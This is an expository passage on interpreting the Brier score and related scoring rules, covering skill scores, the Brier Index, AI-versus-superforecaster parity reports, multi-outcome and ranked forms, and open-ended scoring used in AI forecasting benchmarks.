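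Skill against the base rate is the difference between resolution and calibration error, divided by uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error. A forecaster who can tell which days are more likely to bring the event can still do worse than the base rate by stating probabilities that are too extreme.

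The result depends heavily on the reference. The rain forecaster's score of 0.22 could give any of these:

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30%, from past records | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Always 50%, the actual base rate | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| A rival forecaster | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Siegert recommends using as the reference whatever forecast people would fall back on if the one under test were unavailable, and considers the base rate often too weak. One example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, assessed with a score related to the Brier score but designed for numerical quantities. The forecasts' error was about 36% lower than that of a reference based on the whole period's temperatures. Temperatures were rising, however, and the error was only 23% lower than that of a reference based on the previous summer.

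The difference can be even larger for questions about world events. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms, where a market price or crowd forecast already exists. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083 on 57 of these questions, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters' skill score is 67% against a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17% against the market.

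*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that the skill score remains proper if the scorer fixes the reference in advance, because it then only shifts and rescales the Brier score. If the scorer instead calculates the base rate from the outcomes being scored, the skill score is no longer exactly proper, and the reference has an unfair advantage. Some tests of free-form answers use the name "Brier skill score" for a score with a different reference.

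### Common misreadings

Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, lists five mistakes that medical researchers make in reading the score. To illustrate them, Hoessly simulated patients whose outcomes depended on chance and a known risk. A perfect forecast is one that states each patient's risk exactly. For smoking and osteoporosis, the risks came from statistical models of data from an American health survey. With 1,000 patients per sample, the median scores included these:

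| Patients' risks | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | Perfect | 0.167 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | Random errors of up to 20 points | 0.179 |
| Concentrated more around 50% | Perfect | 0.200 |
| Smoking (26% of people) | Perfect | 0.168 |
| Osteoporosis (7% of people) | Perfect | 0.054 |
| Osteoporosis (7% of people) | All 10 points too high | 0.064 |

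None of the perfect forecasts had a Brier score of 0. A patient with a 20% risk either has the disease or doesn't, so even the correct forecast of 20% differs from the outcome. To score 0, every forecast must be either 0% or 100%, and every one must be right. Hoessly would take such a score as a sign of an error in the analysis. For a language model, it would suggest that the model had already seen the outcomes.

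The table also shows why scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. The osteoporosis forecasts that were always 10 points too high scored far better than the perfect smoking forecasts because osteoporosis is rarer. Similarly, a forecaster who always says 10% about events with a 10% base rate scores 0.09 without telling any two cases apart. A second forecaster, who correctly sorts events with a 50% base rate into those with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance, scores 0.16. That looks worse, but the second forecaster has a skill score of 36% against the base rate, compared with zero for the first.

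Matching the base rates of two sets of questions does not make their Brier scores comparable, because the sets can still differ in difficulty. The evenly spread risks and the risks concentrated around 50% have the same base rate, but the flawed forecasts for the first group scored better than the perfect forecasts for the second. Murphy's uncertainty term does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the base rate. It is 0.25 for a hundred coin tosses, and also for a hundred questions with obvious answers if half of the answers are yes.

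For questions on mixed subjects, the base rate depends on the wording. Suppose a set of questions has a 10% base rate, and an organizer rewrites half of them to ask whether the event will fail to happen. A forecaster who always said 10% now says 90% on the rewritten questions and 10% on the rest. The Brier score is still 0.09, but the base rate is now 50% and the skill score has risen from 0 to 64%. Skill against the base rate is therefore most informative when all the questions ask the same thing, such as whether it will rain in one city. For mixed questions, a market price or another forecast specific to each question is a better reference. Methods that adjust for difficulty when forecasters answered different questions build on the same idea.

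A lower score does not necessarily mean better calibration, even on the same questions. In the rain example, saying 50% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.25, while the miscalibrated forecaster scored 0.22. Hoessly also compared forecasts that were always 10 points too high with forecasts that were 10 points too high or too low at random. When patients' risks were evenly spread, both sets of forecasts had a median score of 0.176. The constant error is a calibration error, which the forecaster could remove by subtracting 10 points. The random errors mostly cancel out among patients with the same forecast, so they instead reduce resolution, which the forecaster cannot restore by replacing each forecast value with another.

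A model whose Brier score is close to the base rate's may still be useful. For smoking, the perfect forecasts beat the base rate by only 0.026, a skill score of about 13%. For osteoporosis, the skill score was about 17%. No model could have done better in these simulations, though a real model with more information about each patient might. When risks ranged from 0% to 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than the base rate by chance in 6% of samples of 300 patients.

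### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, wanted a number that would be easier to read than the Brier score. In early 2026 superforecasters led its ranking with a score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. Kučinskas and colleagues argued that few readers could tell whether 0.086 was good or whether the gap was large, because the score is in squared units. Decision makers also expected higher numbers to be better. The institute therefore made the Brier Index its main measure:

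Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters had an index of 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. A forecaster who gave a probability of 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that did not would get the same index as the superforecasters. The average distance between forecasts and outcomes is usually smaller than the square root of the Brier score.

The index solves the problem of units, but it still depends on how hard the questions are. The forecaster who always says 10% about events with a 10% base rate has an index of 70%, close to that of the superforecasters, while the able forecaster on the even-odds events has 60%.

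Kučinskas and colleagues also state that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks scores in the same order as the Brier score. A reader questioned this in a comment on their post, with good reason, since preserving the order of scores does not preserve the order of their expected values. On a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. This incentive shrinks over more questions as luck averages out. If a forecaster believes that each of a hundred independent events has a 70% chance, the best single probability to report for all of them is about 70.2%.

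The change of scale did not affect the rankings, but it moved the date at which the institute expected AI to match superforecasters from March 2027 to May 2027. The first date came from a straight line through the best models' Brier scores, and the second from a straight line through their index values. Because the index uses a square root, the same improvement in the Brier score adds more points when the score is already low. Going from 0.25 to 0.20 adds 5.3 points, and going from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 9.3. Steady progress on the index therefore means smaller and smaller improvements in the Brier score, so the gap takes longer to close.

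Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other. They had only about two years of data from a few models, and the 95% interval for the later date ran from April 2026 to May 2028.

### Reports of parity since then

The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, ten months ahead of the projection but within its interval. A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, differed in accuracy from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. But a high p-value does not prove that the two are equally accurate, and the institute noted that its estimates were uncertain.

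Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected to the reliance on the 2024 human forecasts, which the superforecasters made largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their results. It also said that AI systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

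Dominus tested this second concern by using the market price as the reference forecast. Of 527 entrants on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. The test was somewhat harsh because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the prompts was ten days older and slightly less accurate. But it suggests that much of the accuracy on these questions, for people as well as AI, was available from the market.

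Dominus also found that the published index is not comparable over time. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment includes a constant for the average difficulty of all the questions, and as that constant rose, the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points. A chart of the index over time would therefore show a false decline in human accuracy.

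A competition with new human forecasts avoids the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat the ten best bots that summer by only 0.26 points per question on the platform's own score. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. These results support the claim that the two teams were on par, though four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

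## Scoring a forecast over three or more listed outcomes

Many questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of five parties will win the most seats in an election. If exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen, forecasters still get the best expected Brier score by reporting their honest probabilities. But the score is harder to interpret than for a yes-or-no event, because it depends on the number of listed outcomes and on how the forecaster divides the probability among the ones that don't happen.

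### The sum form and its expected loss

Suppose there are K outcomes. Write p₁, p₂, …, p_K for the stated probabilities, which add up to 1, and set y to 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. The sum form is

(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

Each term is the single-event score for a yes-or-no question about one outcome, such as whether a particular party will win. A forecaster who gives three parties 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the 50% party wins. The score is 0.78 if the 30% party wins and 0.98 if the 20% party wins.

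If outcome i happens, its term is (1 − p_i)², or 1 − 2p_i + p_i², and every other term is just the square of its probability. The whole loss is therefore

1 − 2p_i + ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² stands for the sum of the squared probabilities. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, …, q_K expects the average of these losses, weighted by the beliefs:

1 − 2(p₁q₁ + … + p_Kq_K) + ‖p‖²

Adding and subtracting ‖q‖² turns this into

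‖p − q‖² + 1 − ‖q‖²

A forecaster who reports probabilities p and believes q expects a loss of ‖p − q‖² + 1 − ‖q‖². Only the first term, the sum of the squared gaps between report and belief, depends on the report. It is zero if every probability matches the belief and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper for any number of outcomes. An honest forecaster therefore expects a loss of 1 − ‖q‖², which is 0.62 for beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%. Reporting 60%, 25% and 15% instead raises the expected loss to 0.635, and reporting certainty in the first outcome raises it to 1.

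### Landmarks on the scale

A forecaster who gives one outcome 100% scores 0 if it happens and 2 if it doesn't. The 2 is made up of 1 point for the outcome that received 100% and did not happen, and 1 point for the outcome that received 0% and did.

A uniform forecast gives every outcome a probability of 1/K and scores 1 − 1/K whatever happens. That is 0.5 for two outcomes, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. No other forecast has a guaranteed score, because the loss depends on p_i, the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and only a uniform forecast gives every outcome the same probability. Some testers therefore substitute a uniform forecast when a real one is missing.

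The same score can be good or bad depending on the number of outcomes. One small model that Ye and colleagues trained averaged 0.539 on their yes-or-no Polymarket questions and 0.797 on those with more options. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.5 on the yes-or-no questions, so the model did worse than that. On the questions with more options, it did better than a uniform forecast, which would have averaged about 0.83.

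The person who writes the question often decides how many outcomes it lists. Suppose a forecaster gives the governing party a 60% chance of winning and "any other party" 40%. The expected loss is 0.48. If the question instead lists four other parties separately and the forecaster gives each of them 10%, the expected loss rises to 0.60, even though the governing party's chance is still 60%. The uniform forecast's score rises more, from 0.5 to 0.8, so the forecaster's expected skill score against it increases from 4% to 25%.

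A score near 2 usually indicates a confident mistake, but a language model can also get one by misspelling an option. Ye and colleagues match option names exactly and count any probability on an unrecognized name as probability on a wrong option. A model that gives 100% to the right option but misspells its name therefore scores 2.

### Dividing by two or by the number of outcomes

Some authors divide the sum form by 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Others divide it by K to get the average squared error per outcome. All three versions are called the "Brier score".

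| Forecast | Sum form | Divided by 2 | Divided by K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 2 outcomes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform over 3 outcomes | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Uniform over 10 outcomes | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Certain and wrong, 3 outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Certain and wrong, 10 outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |

Dividing the score by K, the number of outcomes, makes forecasts on long lists look very good. A forecaster who knows nothing about ten outcomes and gives each a 10% chance scores 0.09, the same as someone who gives rain a 70% chance on a day when it rains.

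The choice of divisor can change who ranks first only when the questions have different numbers of outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer a two-outcome question and a ten-outcome question. On the two-outcome question, Ann gives 80% to the right answer and Ben gives 50%. On the ten-outcome question, Ann gives 10% to each outcome, while Ben gives 40% to the right answer and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

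| | Two outcomes | Ten outcomes | Average, sum form | Average, divided by K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.065 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.145 |

Ben wins under the sum form, but Ann wins by a wide margin when each question's score is divided by K, because the ten-outcome question then counts a fifth as much as the two-outcome question.

Software can mix the scales without warning. By default, the *brier_score_loss* function in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, halves the score for two outcomes but not for more. A uniform forecast then scores 0.25 on a yes-or-no question and 0.667 on a three-way question. Averaging the two scores gives yes-or-no questions half the weight they would have under the sum form. Since version 1.7, the function has had a setting that applies the same scale to both kinds of question.

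### How the rest of the probability is spread

Two forecasters can give the same probability to what happens and still get different scores. If both give the true outcome 50%, the score depends on what they did with the other 50%:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.50
- (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) scores 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375

The Brier score squares each error, so one large error adds more to the score than two smaller errors with the same total. Two forecasts that both give 50% to the outcome that occurs have the same log loss, 0.69, but their Brier scores can differ if they divide the other 50% differently. Statisticians call the log score local because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurs.

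A local score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Whether a score should be local depends on who will use the forecast. Someone who prepared for an outcome that did not happen was misled more by a forecast that gave it 50% than by one that gave it 25%, and the Brier score counts that error. But for people who only want to know how strongly the forecaster expected what happened, the split of the remaining probability among the other outcomes only adds noise to the score.

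### When a wrong first choice scores better

The spread of the remainder can even outweigh having the right favorite. Suppose the first of three outcomes happens:

| Forecast | Favorite | Brier score (sum form) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Right | 0.653 | 1.08 |
| (0.48, 0.52, 0) | Wrong | 0.541 | 0.73 |

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, used a nearly identical pair of forecasts to argue that the Brier and log scores are flawed. They call a rule "superior" if every forecast with the right favorite scores better than every forecast with a wrong favorite.

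With two outcomes, a forecast that favors the true outcome always gets a Brier score below 0.5, and one that favors the wrong outcome always scores above it. With three or more outcomes, the two ranges overlap. If there are K outcomes, a forecast that favors the true one can score nearly as badly as 1 − 1/K, when it is almost uniform. A forecast that favors a wrong outcome can score nearly as well as 0.5, when it divides almost all the probability between that outcome and the true one. For ten outcomes, the ranges overlap between 0.5 and 0.9.

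But the ranking in the table is reasonable for judging probabilities. The forecast with the wrong favorite gave 48% to what happened and correctly ruled out the third outcome. The other forecast was almost uniform, and its favorite led by only one percentage point. A machine that sends each parcel to one of three depots uses only the favorite. The forecast of 48% was more useful for someone deciding how much insurance to buy against each outcome.

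### Penalties for a wrong first choice

Ahmadian and colleagues make the Brier score superior by adding a penalty of (K − 1)/K whenever the favorite is wrong. For three outcomes, the penalty is 0.667. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) later shows that any penalty larger than the overlap between the two ranges is enough. The overlap is (K − 2)/(2K), which for three outcomes is 0.167, a quarter of the original penalty. In the example above, a penalty of 0.17 would raise the score of the forecast with the wrong favorite from 0.541 to 0.711, which is worse than the other forecast's 0.653.

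The penalty gives forecasters no reason to misreport. The expected penalty is lowest when the reported favorite is the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely, which is always true of an honest report. An honest report also minimizes the expected Brier score, and no other report does. Adding a penalty of any size to the Brier score therefore gives a strictly proper rule.

This argument can fail when outcomes tie for the highest probability in a forecast. Ahmadian reports that the code released with the original proposal counts such a forecast as correct if the true outcome is among those tied. A uniform forecast then never incurs the penalty, since all its outcomes are tied. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% and reports them honestly expects a Brier loss of 0.62 and a penalty of 0.333, for a total of 0.953. Reporting a uniform forecast instead lowers the total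 to 0.667.

Treating every tie as wrong also fails. If a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, an honest report always incurs the penalty, but moving a tiny amount of probability from one tied outcome to the other avoids it 40% of the time. Ahmadian solves this by breaking ties in a fixed order, such as by always choosing the tied outcome listed first. Dividing the credit equally among the tied outcomes, as Ye and colleagues do when they measure accuracy, would also keep the rule strictly proper.

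Neural networks almost never produce exact ties, so Ahmadian does not think ties affected the published experiments. But people and language models often give round numbers, which makes ties more likely, and a forecaster who knows the rule could create one on purpose.

The penalized score changes abruptly when the favorite changes. Moving one percentage point from the first outcome to the second turns a forecast of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) into (0.33, 0.34, 0.33). If the first outcome happens, this change raises the ordinary Brier score from 0.653 to 0.673, but it raises the score with the original penalty from 0.653 to 1.340.

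Evidence that the penalty helps in practice is weak. Ahmadian and colleagues trained neural networks on nine datasets and used different scores to choose which version of each network to keep. Versions chosen with the penalized scores consistently had higher F1 scores. This is unsurprising because F1 measures how well a model classifies cases, and the penalty gives more weight to classification errors.

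According to Ahmadian, those experiments also used a much larger penalty than intended. The penalty formula is meant for the sum form, but the released code applied it to a Brier score divided by K. With 13 classes, this was equivalent to adding 12 to the sum form instead of 0.92, so the score mostly reflected the number of errors. The pseudocode in the 2024 preprint correctly divides the penalty by K as well.

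Ahmadian's experiments were inconclusive. With ten classes, the average F1 score rose as the penalty increased, but the rise was not distinguishable from noise. The pattern did not appear in a test with 47 classes.

### Accuracy and Brier scores for language models

A forecaster who picks the right favorite more often can still have a worse Brier score over a set of questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to the favorite on every three-way question, divides the rest evenly and is right 58% of the time. Another does the same with 60% instead of 90% and is right 56% of the time. The first averages 0.73 and the second 0.59, because the first is overconfident and scores much worse when the favorite is wrong.

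Ye and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy of this kind between two OpenAI models. In the setting where the models researched each question from scratch with search tools, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Brier score (sum form) | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.69% | 0.564 | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.36% | 0.554 | 4.49% |

GPT-5.5 chose the right outcome more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol had better Brier and log scores. The accuracy gap of 1.33 points is not much larger than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were 0.7 and 0.9 points for the two models.

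Unusable forecasts may account for all of GPT-5.5's lead in accuracy over GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues replaced them with uniform forecasts, which had an average accuracy of 22.9% across all the questions. If the unusable forecasts were on typical questions, the remaining forecasts were about 57.9% accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for GPT-5.5. The lead is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.5 was better at picking the most likely outcome.

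### Ordered outcomes and the ranked probability score

The Brier score ignores any order among the outcomes. This suits a lottery. If the winning number is 10, a guess of 9 is no closer than a guess of 49, as Constantinou and Fenton point out in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*. For temperatures, 9 degrees is closer to 10 than 49 is, so a scorer may want to give credit for a near miss.

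The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, does this by comparing cumulative probabilities. Put the outcomes in order. For each of the first K − 1 positions, add up the forecast probabilities to that point and call the total P_i. Let O_i be 1 if the outcome that happened is at or before that point and 0 if it comes later. The score is

[(P₁ − O₁)² + … + (P_{K−1} − O_{K−1})²] / (K − 1)

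The ranked probability score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For a football match with the outcomes in the order home win, draw, away win, P₁ is the probability of a home win and P₂ is the probability that the home team does not lose. The score is the average of the single-event Brier scores for these two yes-or-no forecasts. It is strictly proper because each of those Brier scores is, and because the two cumulative probabilities determine the probabilities of all three outcomes. With only two outcomes there is a single cumulative probability, so the score equals the single-event Brier score, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) shows.

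Two forecasts both give the home team a 60% chance of winning. The first gives the draw 30% and the away win 10%, and the second gives the draw 10% and the away win 30%. If the home team wins, the first forecast scores (0.4² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.085 and the second scores (0.4² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.125.

| Result | Ranked score, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Ranked score, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | Brier score, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Brier score, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
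|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Draw | 0.185 | 0.225 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Away win | 0.585 | 0.425 | 1.26 | 0.86 |

After a home win, the forecasts get the same Brier score, but the one with more of its remaining probability on the draw gets a better ranked score.

### The dispute over football

Constantinou and Fenton argue that football results are ordered, because an away team one goal behind needs one goal to draw and two to win. They devised five imaginary matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and judged by intuition which forecast was better. Of the scoring rules they tested, only the ranked probability score gave the better score to the forecast they had chosen in all five matches.

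In their most controversial case, the home team wins. One forecast gave probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for a home win, a draw and an away win, and the other gave (0.55, 0.10, 0.35). Lower scores are better on both rules. The second forecast has the better Brier score, 0.335 against 0.455, because it gave a higher probability to the home win. The first has the better ranked score, 0.126 against 0.163. Constantinou and Fenton defend the ranked score's result with the example of a gambler who bets that the home team will not lose. The first forecast gave that bet a 95% chance of winning, and the second gave it only 65%.

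In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better. The same objection applies to Ahmadian and colleagues' requirement that a forecast giving the highest probability to the actual outcome always score better than one that doesn't. For the gambler, Wheatcroft recommends scoring forecasts of "the home team will not lose" separately, because a forecaster may be good at those and bad at telling home wins from draws.

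Wheatcroft also ran simulations to see how quickly each rule identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The simulations used probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. For each simulated match, one forecaster reported the true probabilities and a rival reported slightly different ones. When the rival's errors were small, the log score gave the better forecaster the better score most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked score. With larger errors, the Brier score and the ranked score generally did not differ significantly.

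One of Wheatcroft's other tests shows why the ranked score can need more matches to identify the correct forecast. The test compared two forecasts for a home win, draw and away win, (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), each equally likely to be correct for any given match. Both give a home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence for either, and the Brier and log scores then rate them equally. The ranked score still favors the forecast with the higher probability of a draw. This irrelevant difference adds noise, and a rough calculation suggests that the ranked score needs about 60% more matches than the Brier score to be equally reliable.

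The simulations are good evidence against the ranked score when one forecaster knows the true probabilities. But real forecasters are all imperfect, and Wheatcroft left open which kinds of imperfect forecast a score should prefer. The ranked score makes sense for users who lose less from a near miss. For example, a grower hit by heavy frost loses less after expecting light frost than after expecting none. A gambler who bets on a draw, however, loses the same amount whichever team wins.

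Researchers still differ over which score to use. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses the ranked score as its main measure for Italian football, while *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) uses a log loss. Both also report the Brier score. The second paper divides the log loss by three and the ranked score by two but leaves the Brier score as a sum, so its scores are on different scales.

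### Scoring only the chosen answer

Some tests of language models ask for one answer and a confidence instead of a probability for every option. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents questions about past events and let the agents use only evidence from before a simulated forecast date. On multiple-choice questions, an agent with confidence c in its chosen option scores (1 − c)² if the option is right and c² if it is wrong. Chi and colleagues call this a "reduced multiclass scoring rule".

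It is the single-event Brier score for the question "Is my answer right?", so an agent that has settled on an answer does best by stating its confidence honestly. But the score ignores how the agent would have divided the rest of the probability. Suppose an agent chooses the first of three options with 50% confidence:

| Full forecast | True outcome | Chosen answer only | Sum form |
|---|---|---|---|
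| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | First | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | First | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Second | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Second | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Third | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The reduced score is 0.25 in every row, even where the agent had given the actual outcome a probability of zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that the sum form is never lower than the score for the favorite alone, so results under the two rules are not comparable.

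The reduced score can also reward ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about ten options and honestly reports 10% confidence in one of them has an expected score of 0.09. An agent that knows enough to give one option 50% has an expected score of 0.25. The first agent gets the better (lower) score because it can be fairly sure that its answer is wrong.

Under this rule, an agent can get a better expected score by choosing an unlikely answer than by choosing the most likely one. With beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%, choosing the most likely option and reporting 50% has an expected score of 0.25, while choosing the least likely and reporting 20% has an expected score of 0.16 (lower is better). An agent that is sure one option is impossible can get a perfect score by choosing it with 0% confidence. Chi and colleagues also report accuracy, which would expose this strategy because the chosen answers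 would nearly always be wrong. Asking for a probability for every option and using the sum form would remove the incentive to choose unlikely answers.

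## Scoring open-ended answers when no outcomes are listed

The sum form needs a list of outcomes, which many questions don't have. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, including who would be Nepal's next prime minister. The agents could search a news archive that grew by one day at a time. They got no list of candidates, so they had to think of names and give each one a probability.

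*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that foresight often means thinking of possibilities that nobody would have listed. One of its example questions asks which company the US government will buy more than 5% of. A short list that included the right company would give away much of the answer.

A list of possible answers can contain accidental clues to the right one. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right options in multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model was right 41% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

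A scorer can still use the sum form when no outcomes are listed, because an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to the sum unless it happens. The scorer needs to include only the answers the forecaster named and the correct answer.

### One guess with a confidence

Chandak and colleagues ask for a single answer and a probability p that it is right. They score this as a forecast that gives p to the named answer and zero to every other. If the answer is right, the sum form is (1 − p)². If it is wrong, the named answer adds p² and the true answer, which had zero probability, adds 1. Subtracting these losses from 1 gives the one-guess score:

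1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right

−p² if it is wrong

Higher scores are better. A forecaster with zero confidence scores 0 whatever the answer.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

A forecaster who believes their answer has probability q of being correct, and reports probability p, expects a score of 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². The best report is therefore p = q, which has an expected score of q². Since q² grows with q, the forecaster should also name the answer they think is most likely. If they believe three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the first has an expected score of 0.25 and naming the last has an expected score of 0.04.

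The rule that Chi and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions also scores one answer and a confidence, but it favors unlikely answers. The one-guess score reverses that rule's sign and adds one point for a right answer, and the extra point keeps the score from favoring unlikely answers. Chandak and colleagues note that other researchers had already used the same score as a reward to train language models.

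They call the one-guess score the "Brier score", which can be confusing because their paper also reports a Brier score for yes-or-no questions, on a scale from −1 to 0. A score of 0 is perfect on that scale, but on the one-guess scale it is what a forecaster gets for having no confidence in any answer.

Chandak and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is "technically incorrect" to assign zero probability to every answer the forecaster doesn't name. Someone who gives one candidate 40% usually thinks that other people might win. The assumption does not affect the incentive to report honestly, because the expected score depends only on the forecaster's belief about the named answer. But the score does not reflect what forecasters believe about the other answers. If two forecasters name Sushila Karki with 40% confidence and Balendra Shah becomes prime minister, both score −0.16, even if one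 thought Shah had a 35% chance and the other had never heard of him. Chandak and colleagues write that forecasters should ideally report every answer to which they give a positive probability, but leave this for later work.

### Several guesses

FutureSim, by many of the same researchers, lets agents name up to five answers. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder covers all the answers the agent did not name. The open-ended score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors for the named answers and the true answer, which gets a probability of zero if the agent did not name it.

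Writing ‖p‖² for the sum of the squared probabilities of the named answers, the score is

2p_i − ‖p‖² if named answer i is right

−‖p‖² if none of them is right

The score runs from 1, for certainty in the right answer, to −1, for certainty in a wrong one. If the forecaster names only one answer, it equals the one-guess score.

Goel and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary forecasts of the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won:

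| Team | Forecast A | Squared error | Forecast B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawks (won) | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.15 | 0.7225 |
| Chiefs | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| Bills | Not named | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 49ers | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.275 | 1.00 | 1.075 |
| Open-ended score | | 0.725 | | −0.075 |

The squared probabilities happen to sum to 0.375 in both forecasts, so the 0.8 difference between their scores is twice the difference between their probabilities for the Seahawks.

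Compared with naming no teams, forecast B lost points only for the probabilities it gave the three losing teams. These lowered its score by 0.3525, mostly because of the 55% on the Chiefs. Giving the Seahawks 15% raised its score by 0.2775, because it reduced the squared error for them from 1 to 0.7225. Goel and colleagues say that B's main penalty is this 0.7225, but it is only the largest squared error, not a loss compared with naming no teams.

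Goel and colleagues' project web page shows a real forecast for the question about Nepal. GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah 34%, Khagendra Sunar 18%, Sushila Karki 12%, Kulman Ghising 8% and Gagan Thapa 5%. These probabilities add up to 77%, and their squares add up to about 0.171. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast scores 2 × 0.34 − 0.171 = 0.509. It would have scored 0.069 if Karki had won and −0.171 if the winner had been someone GPT 5.5 did not name.

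The unassigned 23% does not affect the score. Leaving it out is equivalent to dividing it among an enormous number of people, because the squares of such tiny probabilities add up to almost nothing. Assigning it to "Other" would have lowered the score by 0.23², or about 0.053. "Any other candidate" can be a legitimate option on a question with listed outcomes, but FutureSim never counts such an answer as correct, so its instructions prohibit placeholders like "Other" or "Unknown".

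Agents can revise their forecasts every day until a question resolves. Their instructions are to maximize a time-weighted score, which averages the open-ended score over all the days a question is open. Finding the right answer early therefore raises the score more than finding it the day before the question resolves, and an overconfident mistake lowers the score more the longer the agent leaves it in place.

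### A skill score measured against silence

Goel and colleagues call their measure the "Brier skill score". Their reference forecast is an empty report, which names no answers and so gives the true answer zero probability. Its Brier score in sum form is therefore always 1, and the usual skill score formula, 1 − BS/BS_ref, reduces to 1 − BS. The skill score remains proper because the reference loss is fixed in advance.

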